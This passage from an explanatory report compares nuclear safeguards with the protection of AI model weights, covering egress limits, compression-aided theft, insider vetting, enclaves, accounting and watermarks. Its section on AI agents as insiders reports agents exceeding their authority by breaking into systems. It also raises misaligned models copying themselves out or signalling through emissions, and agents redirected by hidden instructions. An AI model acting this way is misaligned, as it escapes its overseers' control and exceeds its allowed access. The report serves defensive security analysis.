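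A cap on outgoing data does not depend on guessing the thief's methods. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however skilled they are. A DBT has to describe the attackers' tools in some detail, so a defence that works against unknown tools would be valuable.

The critical detection point has a direct counterpart in weight theft. If a lab needs ten minutes to confirm an alarm and cut the connection, it must detect copying that would take 27 minutes within the first 17. If the lab needs two days to respond and the copying would take 185 days, it can detect the theft as late as day 183 and still stop it.

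Even 27 minutes is long compared with a raid lasting 155 seconds, but blowing open a door is much easier to notice than copying a file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which discusses Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for such caps, says a theft time of ten hours would clearly be too short.

Staff also have to recognise an alarm as an attack, and Oak Ridge gives a separate score to the chance that they will. This may be a weak point for AI labs, because the load on their servers varies so much that a thief's activity could look like ordinary use. If a lab cuts the connection after a false alarm, its customers lose access too.

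### How often a slow copy finishes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put the race between copying and detection into a simple model. The thief already has access to the weights and must get them out through the network. The copy takes T days, which is the size of the copied file divided by the amount of data the thief can get out per day. The lab has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, and the theft fails if the lab notices before the copy is complete. The thief's chance of success is therefore:

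(1 − p)^T

In terms of Sandia's formula, the model assumes that the lab responds instantly and always wins.

If the lab has a 1% chance of noticing the copying each day, the 185-day copy succeeds about 16% of the time (0.99^185 ≈ 0.16). If the thief can first make the file 16 times smaller, the copy takes about 12 days and succeeds about 89% of the time.

| Egress limit | Full file: time | Full file: thief succeeds | File 16 times smaller: time | File 16 times smaller: thief succeeds |
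|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | over 99.9% | 100 seconds | over 99.9% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 98% | 2.8 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 83% | 28 hours | 99% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 16% | 12 days | 89% |

To bring the thief's chance of copying the smaller file back down to 16%, the lab would have to cut the limit to about 63 kilobits per second or raise its daily chance of detection from 1% to about 15%. Even 16% would be hard to reconcile with the "high assurance" that the NRC requires of its licensees. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily detection chance of only 0.1%, reasoning that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. At that rate, the thief would complete even the full 185-day copy 83% of the time.

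The sixteenfold figure comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and the smaller of the two that Brown and colleagues tested fully. After they compressed it and gave it some further training, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this sixteenfold compression, although going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold.

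The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression. But it received far less training after compression, so the result does not show that larger models are harder to shrink.

Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. They compressed Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160 and recovered weights very close to the originals, but did not test whether the model still worked. Applying any of these results to a trillion-parameter model is an extrapolation, because such a model is more than a hundred times the size of Qwen2-7B.

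Labs would still be unwise to set a limit based on the full 16-bit size. Companies commonly run models at half or a quarter of that size, which alone would cut 185 days to about 93 or 46. Brown and colleagues also trained a small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to shrink.

A more basic weakness of the formula is that it treats each day as an independent chance of detection. An intruder who gets past the lab's monitoring today will probably get past it tomorrow. Suppose that half of all intruders have a 2% chance of being noticed each day and the other half are invisible to the lab. The average daily chance is still 1%, but a 185-day copy now succeeds about 51% of the time instead of 16%. Slowing the copy further barely helps, because the invisible half will finish eventually. The formula also leaves out that a thief who moves more data may be easier to spot,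 which would favour the lab.

### Leaving room for customers

A lab that sells access to a model can't set the limit close to zero, because the model's answers to customers have to leave too. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. If use is spread evenly over the day, 1 megabit per second is enough for 360,000 such users. A service with 100 million of them needs about 280 megabits per second, and at that rate the two-terabyte file could leave in 16 hours. One image per user per day would raise the traffic about fiftyfold.

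The thief could not use the whole connection without cutting off customers. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could divert at most about one part in 5,000 of the traffic. By their formula, stealing a full-size model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take about 6,000 days from a text-only service, but only 118 days if users also receive images. They suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the systems that assemble and send images and sound, so that the weights sit behind a connection sized for text.

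Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers, since text generally shrinks more than weights do, and then tightening the limit on outgoing data. In the strictest version, the most capable model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply for the customer. A lab could also check that outgoing data are the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with a limit.

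The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes furthest. It would keep the weights, and every system that has to read them, in an isolated network within a single building. Hardware would limit outgoing data so that copying the weights would be impractically slow even if nobody noticed it. This departs from the nuclear approach, since Matter considers physical protection ineffective without timely detection. But a network limit can cause longer delays than any door. At 1 kilobit per second, the two-terabyte file would take about 500 years to copy.

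Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose its own limit. They acknowledge that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a lab would otherwise need other controls. Training one model across several sites would become difficult, because large transfers between the isolated networks would have to travel on encrypted drives. They speculate that sites could exchange updates by drive once a day, but warn that such training may prove infeasible.

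Existing limits are more modest. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the company's first egress limits preliminary and experimental. Anthropic hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would struggle to steal the weights before being detected. The Level 3 protections were not meant to stop state attackers, and a February 2026 Anthropic risk report still placed states with novel attack methods outside their scope.

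According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, the company had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run models for users in such environments soon.

### Carrying the weights out

An egress limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the thief is not on site. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, which take about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second. The nuclear calculation applies fairly directly to this kind of theft because the thief has to get past doors, searches and guards, though the thief may be an employee with permission to be there.

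A stolen drive is harder to detect than stolen nuclear material because it gives off no radiation. Even radiation alarms can fail to stop a theft if staff expect them to go off. In one of Oak Ridge's examples, an employee smuggles uranium past a monitor by carrying it alongside a legitimate sample. A lab that regularly sent encrypted drives between sites would create a similar opportunity, because guards would be used to seeing drives leave.

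Labs may also be less advanced in this area. Anthropic says its prototype isolated environments did not focus on matching physical controls. In October 2026, it added physical security at data centres to its goals.

### Delay that can disappear

A nuclear operator can measure how long a barrier lasts, for example by having engineers attack a copy of the storage-room door with drills and explosives. According to Oak Ridge, the timings come from published values, performance tests and expert estimates. Attackers with better tools may get through faster, but they still have to defeat each barrier in turn.

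The delay from an egress limit is easy to calculate but much harder to guarantee. If the limit is a software setting on a fast connection, an intruder who finds a flaw may be able to switch it off. The connection would then return to 10 gigabits per second, and a copy that would have taken 185 days would take 27 minutes. Nobody can test in advance how long an attacker will need to find a flaw that the defenders don't know about.

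Thiergart and colleagues therefore require hardware to enforce the limit. An intruder can't speed up a line that can physically carry only 1 megabit per second. But the lab also has to be sure that this line is the only way out. Analysts using Sandia's method judge a nuclear site by its weakest route, and they can do this because they can map the doors, walls and ducts that people could move through. In a computer network, the weakest route may be a connection that the lab has forgotten or never knew about. Anthropic reports that introducing egress limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, and this may be one of the limits' most useful effects.

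### Stopping a copy partway

When guards catch thieves at the fence, they recover the uranium, and the next attempt has to start over. Cutting a network connection stops the transfer of model weights, but the thief keeps everything already sent.

Brown and colleagues count an interrupted copy as a failed theft because they assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. That assumption is reasonable if the thief has a tenth of the file, but less so if they have nine-tenths and can come back for the rest. A lab could change the stored weights at regular intervals so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo this for a single layer of a small model, although recovering the whole model appeared much harder.

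A lab that discovers an intruder therefore has to work out how much data could have left since the break-in. In 100 days at 1 megabit per second, a thief using the whole connection could have taken just over half of the two-terabyte file. If the thief had first shrunk the file to a sixteenth of its size, they could have taken eight complete copies in the same time.

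## How does the way AI labs staff research change the insider threat?

An egress limit can slow an intruder, but a lab also has to let some of its own staff past it. Someone has to copy the weights to each new data centre, and many researchers run experiments on them. Any of these people could become an insider, someone with authorised access who steals, sabotages or helps an attacker. The US design basis threat includes insiders. Nuclear sites can plan for them fairly well because few people go near the material and their tasks rarely change. AI labs have more people doing less predictable work, and AI agents now do some of that work too.

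### How nuclear sites limit insiders

US fuel plants that handle weapon-usable material keep it in material access areas, where the walls, floor and roof all serve as barriers. Under federal rules, a plant may admit only people whose jobs require them to be there, and it must observe them while they are inside and search them for hidden material when they leave.

These workers also need a government authorisation, granted after a federal background investigation. At power reactors, the operator does the vetting, but federal law lets it have candidates' fingerprints checked against FBI records. The operator also checks their employment and credit history, talks to references and arranges a psychological assessment. Once hired, workers take random drug and alcohol tests and must report worrying behaviour by colleagues. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five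 years.

Two-person rules cover critical tasks. When a nuclear fuel plant packs material for shipment, at least two people have to witness the weighing, verify the contents with radiation measurements and inspect the seals. A dishonest worker would have to deceive or recruit the other. The rule works because the task is routine. The second person knows what should happen next and can compare the weight with the records.

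### Why research is harder to watch

A second person watching an AI experiment may have nothing to compare it with. RAND (2024) gives the example of a program that reads a single weight. An engineer could run it repeatedly until it had extracted the whole model. A program that lets researchers choose any formula for scoring the model's errors, and then returns the score, could be misused in the same way. A colleague could approve either program in good faith because both resemble ordinary research tools.

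Research also requires many people to use machines that hold the weights, whether they are training a model, fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training) or studying its internal workings (interpretability). RAND noted that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, though this would probably become less common.

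Some of the people with access work for other companies. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The group was reportedly able to use the model, which is less serious than obtaining its weights. Nuclear plants employ many contractors too, but those who enter sensitive areas alone go through the same vetting as permanent staff.

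### How many people have access

No leading lab appears to have published how many people can reach its weights. The most specific public figures are limits that RAND proposed in 2024 for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders:

- 100 people who can run any code they like on the weights, with a tight cap on what comes out
- 50 people with direct access on an isolated network
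- 20 people who can make copies.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab sharply cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming willing to steal the weights, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one person becomes willing then rises with the number of people who have access. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but the same pattern holds for other small values.

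| People with access | Chance of at least one willing thief in a year | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

If every theft requires two people, the last column gives an upper limit on the risk, because the two thieves would also have to find each other. The two-person rule cuts the risk about a hundredfold in a group of 20, but by only a little more than half in a group of 1,000. A lab that copied the nuclear two-person rule without also reducing the number of people with access would get much less protection from it.

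The independence assumption is optimistic when a foreign intelligence service is involved, because an agent inside the lab can help it identify a second recruit. The service can also train people to apply for sensitive jobs. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. A recruiter could approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and pose as someone trying to slow it down.

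Anthropic has left the people closest to its weights out of one of its security targets. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes a version of the company's policy under which Level 3 protections cover "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it temporarily. An equivalent nuclear rule would not require protection against anyone allowed into the vault.

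### Using the weights without holding the file

Because most researchers never need to read the whole file of model weights, a lab can reduce access without stopping their work. RAND suggests three ways to do this. The lab's security team can approve a small set of functions for researchers to use, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. The lab can let researchers run their own code on a server that releases very little data. Or it can let them work freely in a room that has no network connection and that no electronic device may leave.

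The second option shows that an egress limit weakens as the number of users grows. In RAND's example, a researcher with a quota of one gigabyte per month would need about 167 years to take a two-terabyte file. An intruder who controlled 50 such accounts would need 40 months, or only ten to eleven weeks if they first shrank the file to a sixteenth of its size. RAND therefore also recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts.

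The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes making the separation physical. The weights would be kept on isolated networks, called "weight enclaves", containing only the software needed to run the models. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability work would happen inside the enclaves. Other work would take place on a wider research network, also cut off from the internet, which could send requests to a model and receive a limited amount of output.

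Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each program would have to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it could run there. Critical operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian, the most trusted of five staff grades. The lab could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two so that neither could act alone.

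This moves much of the checking from a colleague watching the work to a reviewer who examines the code beforehand. The reviewer has more time, but a theft is still hard to recognise. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually approved operations to leak data, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

### What the enclaves would slow and what they would miss

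Interpretability research would probably suffer most. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. The full record for one token would be 3.2 megabytes. One of RAND's example servers releases 400 kilobytes an hour, so exporting that record would take eight hours. Researchers would have to analyse it inside the enclave, where they could not adjust their code as they went. If an analysis needed ten revisions and each waited one working day for approval, an afternoon's work could take two weeks.

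To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning text from its answers before they leave the enclave. Researchers who study that reasoning would need to work inside the enclave or ask for an exception.

The enclaves would also leave other assets exposed. The wider network would hold research code and run some experiments without full human review, so an insider there could steal methods or sabotage results. Staff would still carry know-how in their heads. An insider can do damage without touching a model's weights, as in the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer accused of taking files about AI chips.

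### Would researchers accept it?

Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting model weights, thinks labs can restrict access without disrupting most of their staff. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo says most lab work does not require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights. The strictest rules would apply only to small groups, though Nevo accepts that most people in those groups would be unhappy about them.

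Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, disagrees in the same article. He says top engineers would join a startup if labs told them to live in rural North Dakota. This is a strong objection to recreating Los Alamos, where the wartime bomb programme kept scientists and their families behind fences. It is a weaker objection to enclaves, because the SL5 draft allows the research network to extend to offices in cities such as San Francisco.

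The objection about lost productivity is harder to answer. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US insider programmes would be prohibitively costly for AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity when protecting algorithmic insights than when protecting weights. Restricting a researcher's access to a file is much less disruptive than stopping researchers from discussing their work with each other.

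As written, the SL5 draft would still burden far more people than Nevo's small groups. Any place where staff can use the research network would have to be a "Red Zone", a sealed area with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and normally no windows. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and only custodians, who are cleared to guard the weights, could enter unescorted. An ordinary researcher would therefore need a custodian's clearance or an escort all day. A lab with 500 researchers would have to clear hundreds of custodians or hire many escorts. The rule may change.

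Neither side has published measurements of how much research would slow. RAND found that its experts most disputed the measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. There is already a good case for moving researchers from full access to limited interfaces, because many could keep doing the same work. The case for putting every researcher in a Red Zone is much weaker, at least until a lab has tried it with a few teams and measured the delay.

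### What a private employer cannot check

Smaller groups would also be easier to vet. Thiergart and colleagues propose a questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, with verified interviews of the candidate and references for the top two grades. People in the third grade would have to report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth would also have to give notice of travel. The lab would rescreen everyone every 13 to 18 months, compared with every five years at a reactor.

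More frequent checks don't make up for poorer information. A company can ask about foreign contacts, but it cannot verify the answers against an intelligence agency's files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and say that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

California, where most frontier labs are based, also restricts how employers use outside investigators to vet candidates. The employer has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence assessment is therefore of little use, because the suspected agent can read it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, who said these rules can prevent checks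 for foreign influence.

The federal government may help AI labs vet their staff. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and it listed help with vetting as one form of support. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the lab only a recommendation. This would bring AI labs closer to nuclear operators, which are often private companies too but can draw on federal checks.

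Ordinary government clearances would exclude much of the workforce, because they generally require US citizenship. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Thiergart also considers the clearance process too slow for the industry.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have access to two of Anthropic's models. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

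Export law already offers a less drastic model. It treats a US company's release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to the employee's country, even if the release happens inside the United States. Defence and chip companies manage this with written plans that specify who may see what. Just Security recommends adapting these plans to AI and scaling the scrutiny to each person's access. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move raw weights would face continuous vetting. This is close to the graded approach at nuclear sites. Chinese nationals would remain a difficult case because they may need individual licences for controlled work, and the rules for military technology generally deny such licences.

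Screening people's contacts and conduct is also better security than relying on their nationality. Ana Montes, an American, spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. RAND notes that Cuba recruited her through her opposition to US policy in Central America. She went undetected that long despite a full clearance system, so labs have good reason to limit what any one cleared person can do.

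### AI agents as authorised workers

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with its own access to tools and computers. Labs give agents access to code and experiments much as they do new researchers, but agents have no debts, relatives, travel or past employers for clearance investigators to ask about. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents had exceeded their authority, including by breaking into other computer systems.

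Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider because they might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

In some respects, AI agents are easier to supervise than people. A lab can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it reads and writes, and withdraw its permissions in seconds. But hidden instructions in a document can redirect an agent even after it has passed every test, and according to the draft, nobody can reliably detect them.

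Agents also weaken the two-person rule. Two employees have different histories and usually different loyalties, but two copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw that leads one copy to approve a harmful program may well lead the other to approve it too. A different model would be a better second reviewer, though models with similar training could still share weaknesses.

Even if a lab keeps most researchers away from the weights, it cannot keep a model away from the machines that run it. Under the SL5 draft, labs would run the most capable models inside the enclaves and carry out the models' experiments outside, in confined environments with few privileges. The egress limit would cap what a model could send over the network. The draft also calls for shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to signal through a computer's electromagnetic emissions.

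AI agents could reduce the number of people who need access by taking over experiments that researchers now run. They could also write more code for the enclaves than human reviewers can read, which would tempt labs to let agents approve each other's programs. A security rule for AI labs would therefore have to specify which approvals must come from a person.

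## Would a lab know that its weights had been taken?

A nuclear plant that fails to stop a theft can still discover it later through material accounting, the practice of measuring nuclear material and checking the results against records to see whether any is missing. Material accounting is slower and less precise than the name suggests, but it works even if nobody saw the thief.

AI labs have nothing equivalent for model weights. A lab might learn of a theft from its logs, from an intelligence agency, or when the stolen model turns up somewhere. It might also never find out. The public record of AI thefts is short, and nobody knows how much is missing from it, which makes it hard to base a DBT on past incidents.

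### How a plant counts its material

At the end of each accounting period, a plant measures everything it holds and compares the total with its books. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plutonium plant starts with 40 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should have 50 kg left. If it measures only 47 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

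A 3 kg difference doesn't necessarily mean someone has stolen material, because powders and liquids stick to pipes and every instrument has some error. A plant that handles countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, should find no difference. The IAEA expects one wherever a plant processes material in bulk. For plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, its benchmark for measurement uncertainty is 1%, or about 8 kg on 800 kg.

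Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. If the plant investigates only shortfalls that measurement error alone would produce less than 5% of the time, its threshold is about 13 kg. After a theft of 8 kg, the measured shortfall would exceed that threshold only about 26% of the time. Cameras, seals and more frequent inventories make detection more likely.

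The IAEA also sets goals for how soon its inspectors should notice a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
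| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These default goals come from the 2001 edition of the glossary, and the IAEA may relax them for countries in which it has more confidence. They are meant to detect governments diverting their own material, but plants can use the same arithmetic to detect theft.

The goals are not especially strict. Plutonium metal could become bomb parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice it was missing. Critics also consider the quantities too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would need to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving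 Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut the quantities to about an eighth, which would bring plutonium down to 1 kg.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

Even a large discrepancy may never be explained. In 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission found that more than 90 kg of highly enriched uranium was unaccounted for at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation's fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. That was over three times the significant quantity.

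The company attributed the shortfall to ordinary processing losses. Some CIA officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. The company's president, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion. The FBI investigated for years, but prosecutors never charged anyone. Congress's auditors reviewed the case in 1978 and could not settle it either. They criticised the agencies involved for failing to work together.

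The innocent explanation has some support. In the mid-1970s, under a new owner, the same plant lost track of another 90 kg or so. Investigators attributed more than half of it to losses the plant had not been recording, including uranium in the floor, in the equipment and on workers' clothes.

A patient thief may not cause a noticeable discrepancy. In 1992, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took a small amount each time and stayed within the losses the plant allowed for. The police caught him by chance when they arrested some of his acquaintances for a different theft.

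Material accounting therefore gives weaker assurance than a bank balance. But investigators at Apollo did learn from it that uranium was unaccounted for, roughly how much, and which plant to search.

### Books that balance after a theft

An AI lab could keep similar books for its weights. Suppose it starts the month with 40 authorised copies of a model, makes 12 more and deletes 10. It should have 42, and when it searches its machines, it finds 42, so the difference is zero. The difference would still be zero if someone had made another copy and taken it home, since copying leaves the original in place.

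Such a register is still worth keeping because it could reveal a missing backup drive or a forgotten copy on a test server, and it would show investigators where a thief might have found the file. But a lab can count only the copies it has access to, so the register would not include a stolen copy held elsewhere.

To discover a copy outside, the lab has to rely on other evidence:

- **Access logs** can show who opened the file. They help only if someone recognises the access as suspicious, and an intruder with enough control over the system may be able to alter or delete them.
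- **Outgoing traffic** can reveal a transfer while it is happening, or later if the lab has kept the records. A drive that someone carries out of the building leaves no trace there.
- **Intelligence agencies** may learn of the theft from a source inside the thief's organisation. They may also decide not to tell the lab, to protect that source.
- **The model itself** may turn up, because the thief publishes it, sells it or uses it carelessly.

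Whether a lab discovers a theft depends partly on the thief's behaviour. A criminal who wants money has to find buyers, and a hacker who wants fame has to publish. A state that wants a research advantage can run the model on a closed network and say nothing, so a lab is least likely to discover the kind of theft that worries governments most.

### What companies have noticed so far

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light in the year since.

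Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks probably began with people who were allowed to have the files, and both became known because someone published the files.

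The best-documented theft from an AI developer is Linwei Ding's at Google. Ding was a software engineer who worked on Google's data centres while secretly involved with two Chinese start-ups. The indictment, U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), sets out the sequence:

- **21 May 2022:** Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He first copies their contents into Apple's Notes application and converts the notes to PDFs, which helps him avoid immediate detection.
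- **2 May 2023:** He makes the last upload in this series.
- **2 December 2023:** He uploads more files, to a second personal account, and Google notices.
- **8 December 2023:** He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything.
- **29 December 2023:** Google learns that he has presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a start-up. It searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads.

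Google took 19 months from the first upload to discover the main theft, although it had the evidence in its own records. It logged employees' file transfers, used software to spot data leaks and compared door-badge records with login locations. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google caught the December upload but didn't find the earlier ones until it heard about the conference.

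In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing.

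Ding took more than 2,000 pages about chips, networking hardware and the software that runs Google's data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He is not known to have taken any weights. Files of that size are much easier to hide in ordinary traffic than terabytes of weights, so Google might have caught a theft of weights sooner. But a foreign intelligence service would presumably be more careful than Ding, whose theft the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

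In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told staff that April, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

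The executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but they did not report the breach to the agencies best placed to check.

### How much a clean record proves

Whether a year without a detected theft should reassure a lab depends on how likely the lab is to notice a theft. Imagine 1,000 labs, each with a 10% chance of losing its weights during the year, and suppose 100 do. If labs notice 95% of thefts, five of those 100 are unaware of their loss. Those five and the 900 labs that kept their weights safe have all detected no theft, so about 0.6% of these 905 labs have lost their weights.

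If labs notice only 30% of thefts, 70 victims are unaware. Now 970 labs have a clean record, and about 7% of those have lost their weights. In general, if *d* is the chance of noticing a theft:

chance of theft despite a clean record = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

| Chance of noticing a theft | Chance that a lab with a clean record has lost its weights |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
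| 30% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

The 90% and 20% rows match the "high" and "low" detection probabilities that the IAEA listed in 2001 for planning its inspections. Nuclear inspectors therefore also accept weak evidence in some cases, but they choose the detection probability in advance and calculate how many samples it requires. No AI lab appears to have published a comparable figure for theft of its weights.

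The gap widens over several labs and years. Suppose five labs each detect no thefts for three years, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one theft went unnoticed is about 8% if the labs notice 95% of thefts, and about 67% if they notice 30%.

The same clean record can be very reassuring or almost worthless, depending on how likely the lab is to notice a theft, which nobody outside the labs knows. Unless the lab has no chance of noticing, a clean record always lowers the estimated probability of theft at least slightly. The 10% is an assumption, and none of this is evidence that someone has stolen a frontier model.

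### Writing a threat description without feedback

The threat assessment behind a DBT relies partly on past attacks. For model weights, the known attackers will mostly be those who were careless or wanted attention.

Suppose the 10% risk comes equally from criminals and foreign states, and that a lab would notice 90% of thefts by criminals but only 10% of thefts by states. After a year in which the lab notices nothing, the chance that criminals have its weights falls from 5% to about 0.5%, while the chance that a state has them falls only to 4.7%. States now account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk instead of half. If the lab does notice a theft, the thief is most likely a criminal. An authority that relied on such cases would therefore prepare labs for the wrong attacker.

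The authority would also struggle to learn from its mistakes. If it set the threat too low and a state copied a model without being detected, the lab would report no thefts, just as it would if its defences had worked. Nuclear authorities also have few thefts to learn from, but they can compare measured stocks with the records even when nobody suspects a theft.

A lab can partly make up for this by measuring its own chance of noticing a theft. Authorised testers could try to take a decoy file as large as the real weights, without warning the security team. Catching one attempt could be luck, so the lab would need to run many. To be 95% confident of noticing at least 95% of such thefts, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The result would apply only to attackers like the testers, so it would be weak evidence about a state with unknown methods. Testing would still be better than assuming that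 security is good because no theft has been noticed.

### Marking each copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. The message can record when and where the lab made the copy. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one chip. They could still read it without error after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens.

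A mark would establish that weights found on someone else's server came from the lab. The investigators at Apollo never had comparable evidence for the missing uranium. If the copy at each site had a different mark, the lab would know which site to investigate. An employee who knew about the marks might be less willing to leak a file. Labs may already have some experience with the technique, since Mistral's chief executive said the copy leaked in 2024 carried a watermark.

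But Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. Heavy compression, which would help a thief get the file out faster, might also damage the mark. A thief with copies from two sites could compare them to see where they differ.

A more basic limitation is that investigators need the weights to read the mark. They can examine a model that the thief has published, or one on a server that the police have seized, but not one on a foreign government's closed network. If the thief sells access to the model and keeps the file private, outsiders see only its answers. Those might resemble the original model's answers, but so might the answers of a model trained by distillation. Lawfare reported that the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation when the company announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In such a case, a watermark could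 help show whether the weights were stolen once the accused developer had released them.

Watermarks are easy enough to add that labs have little reason not to use them. But they mainly help trace leaks, and would do almost nothing to reveal a theft by a state that kept its copy hidden.

### Duties to report

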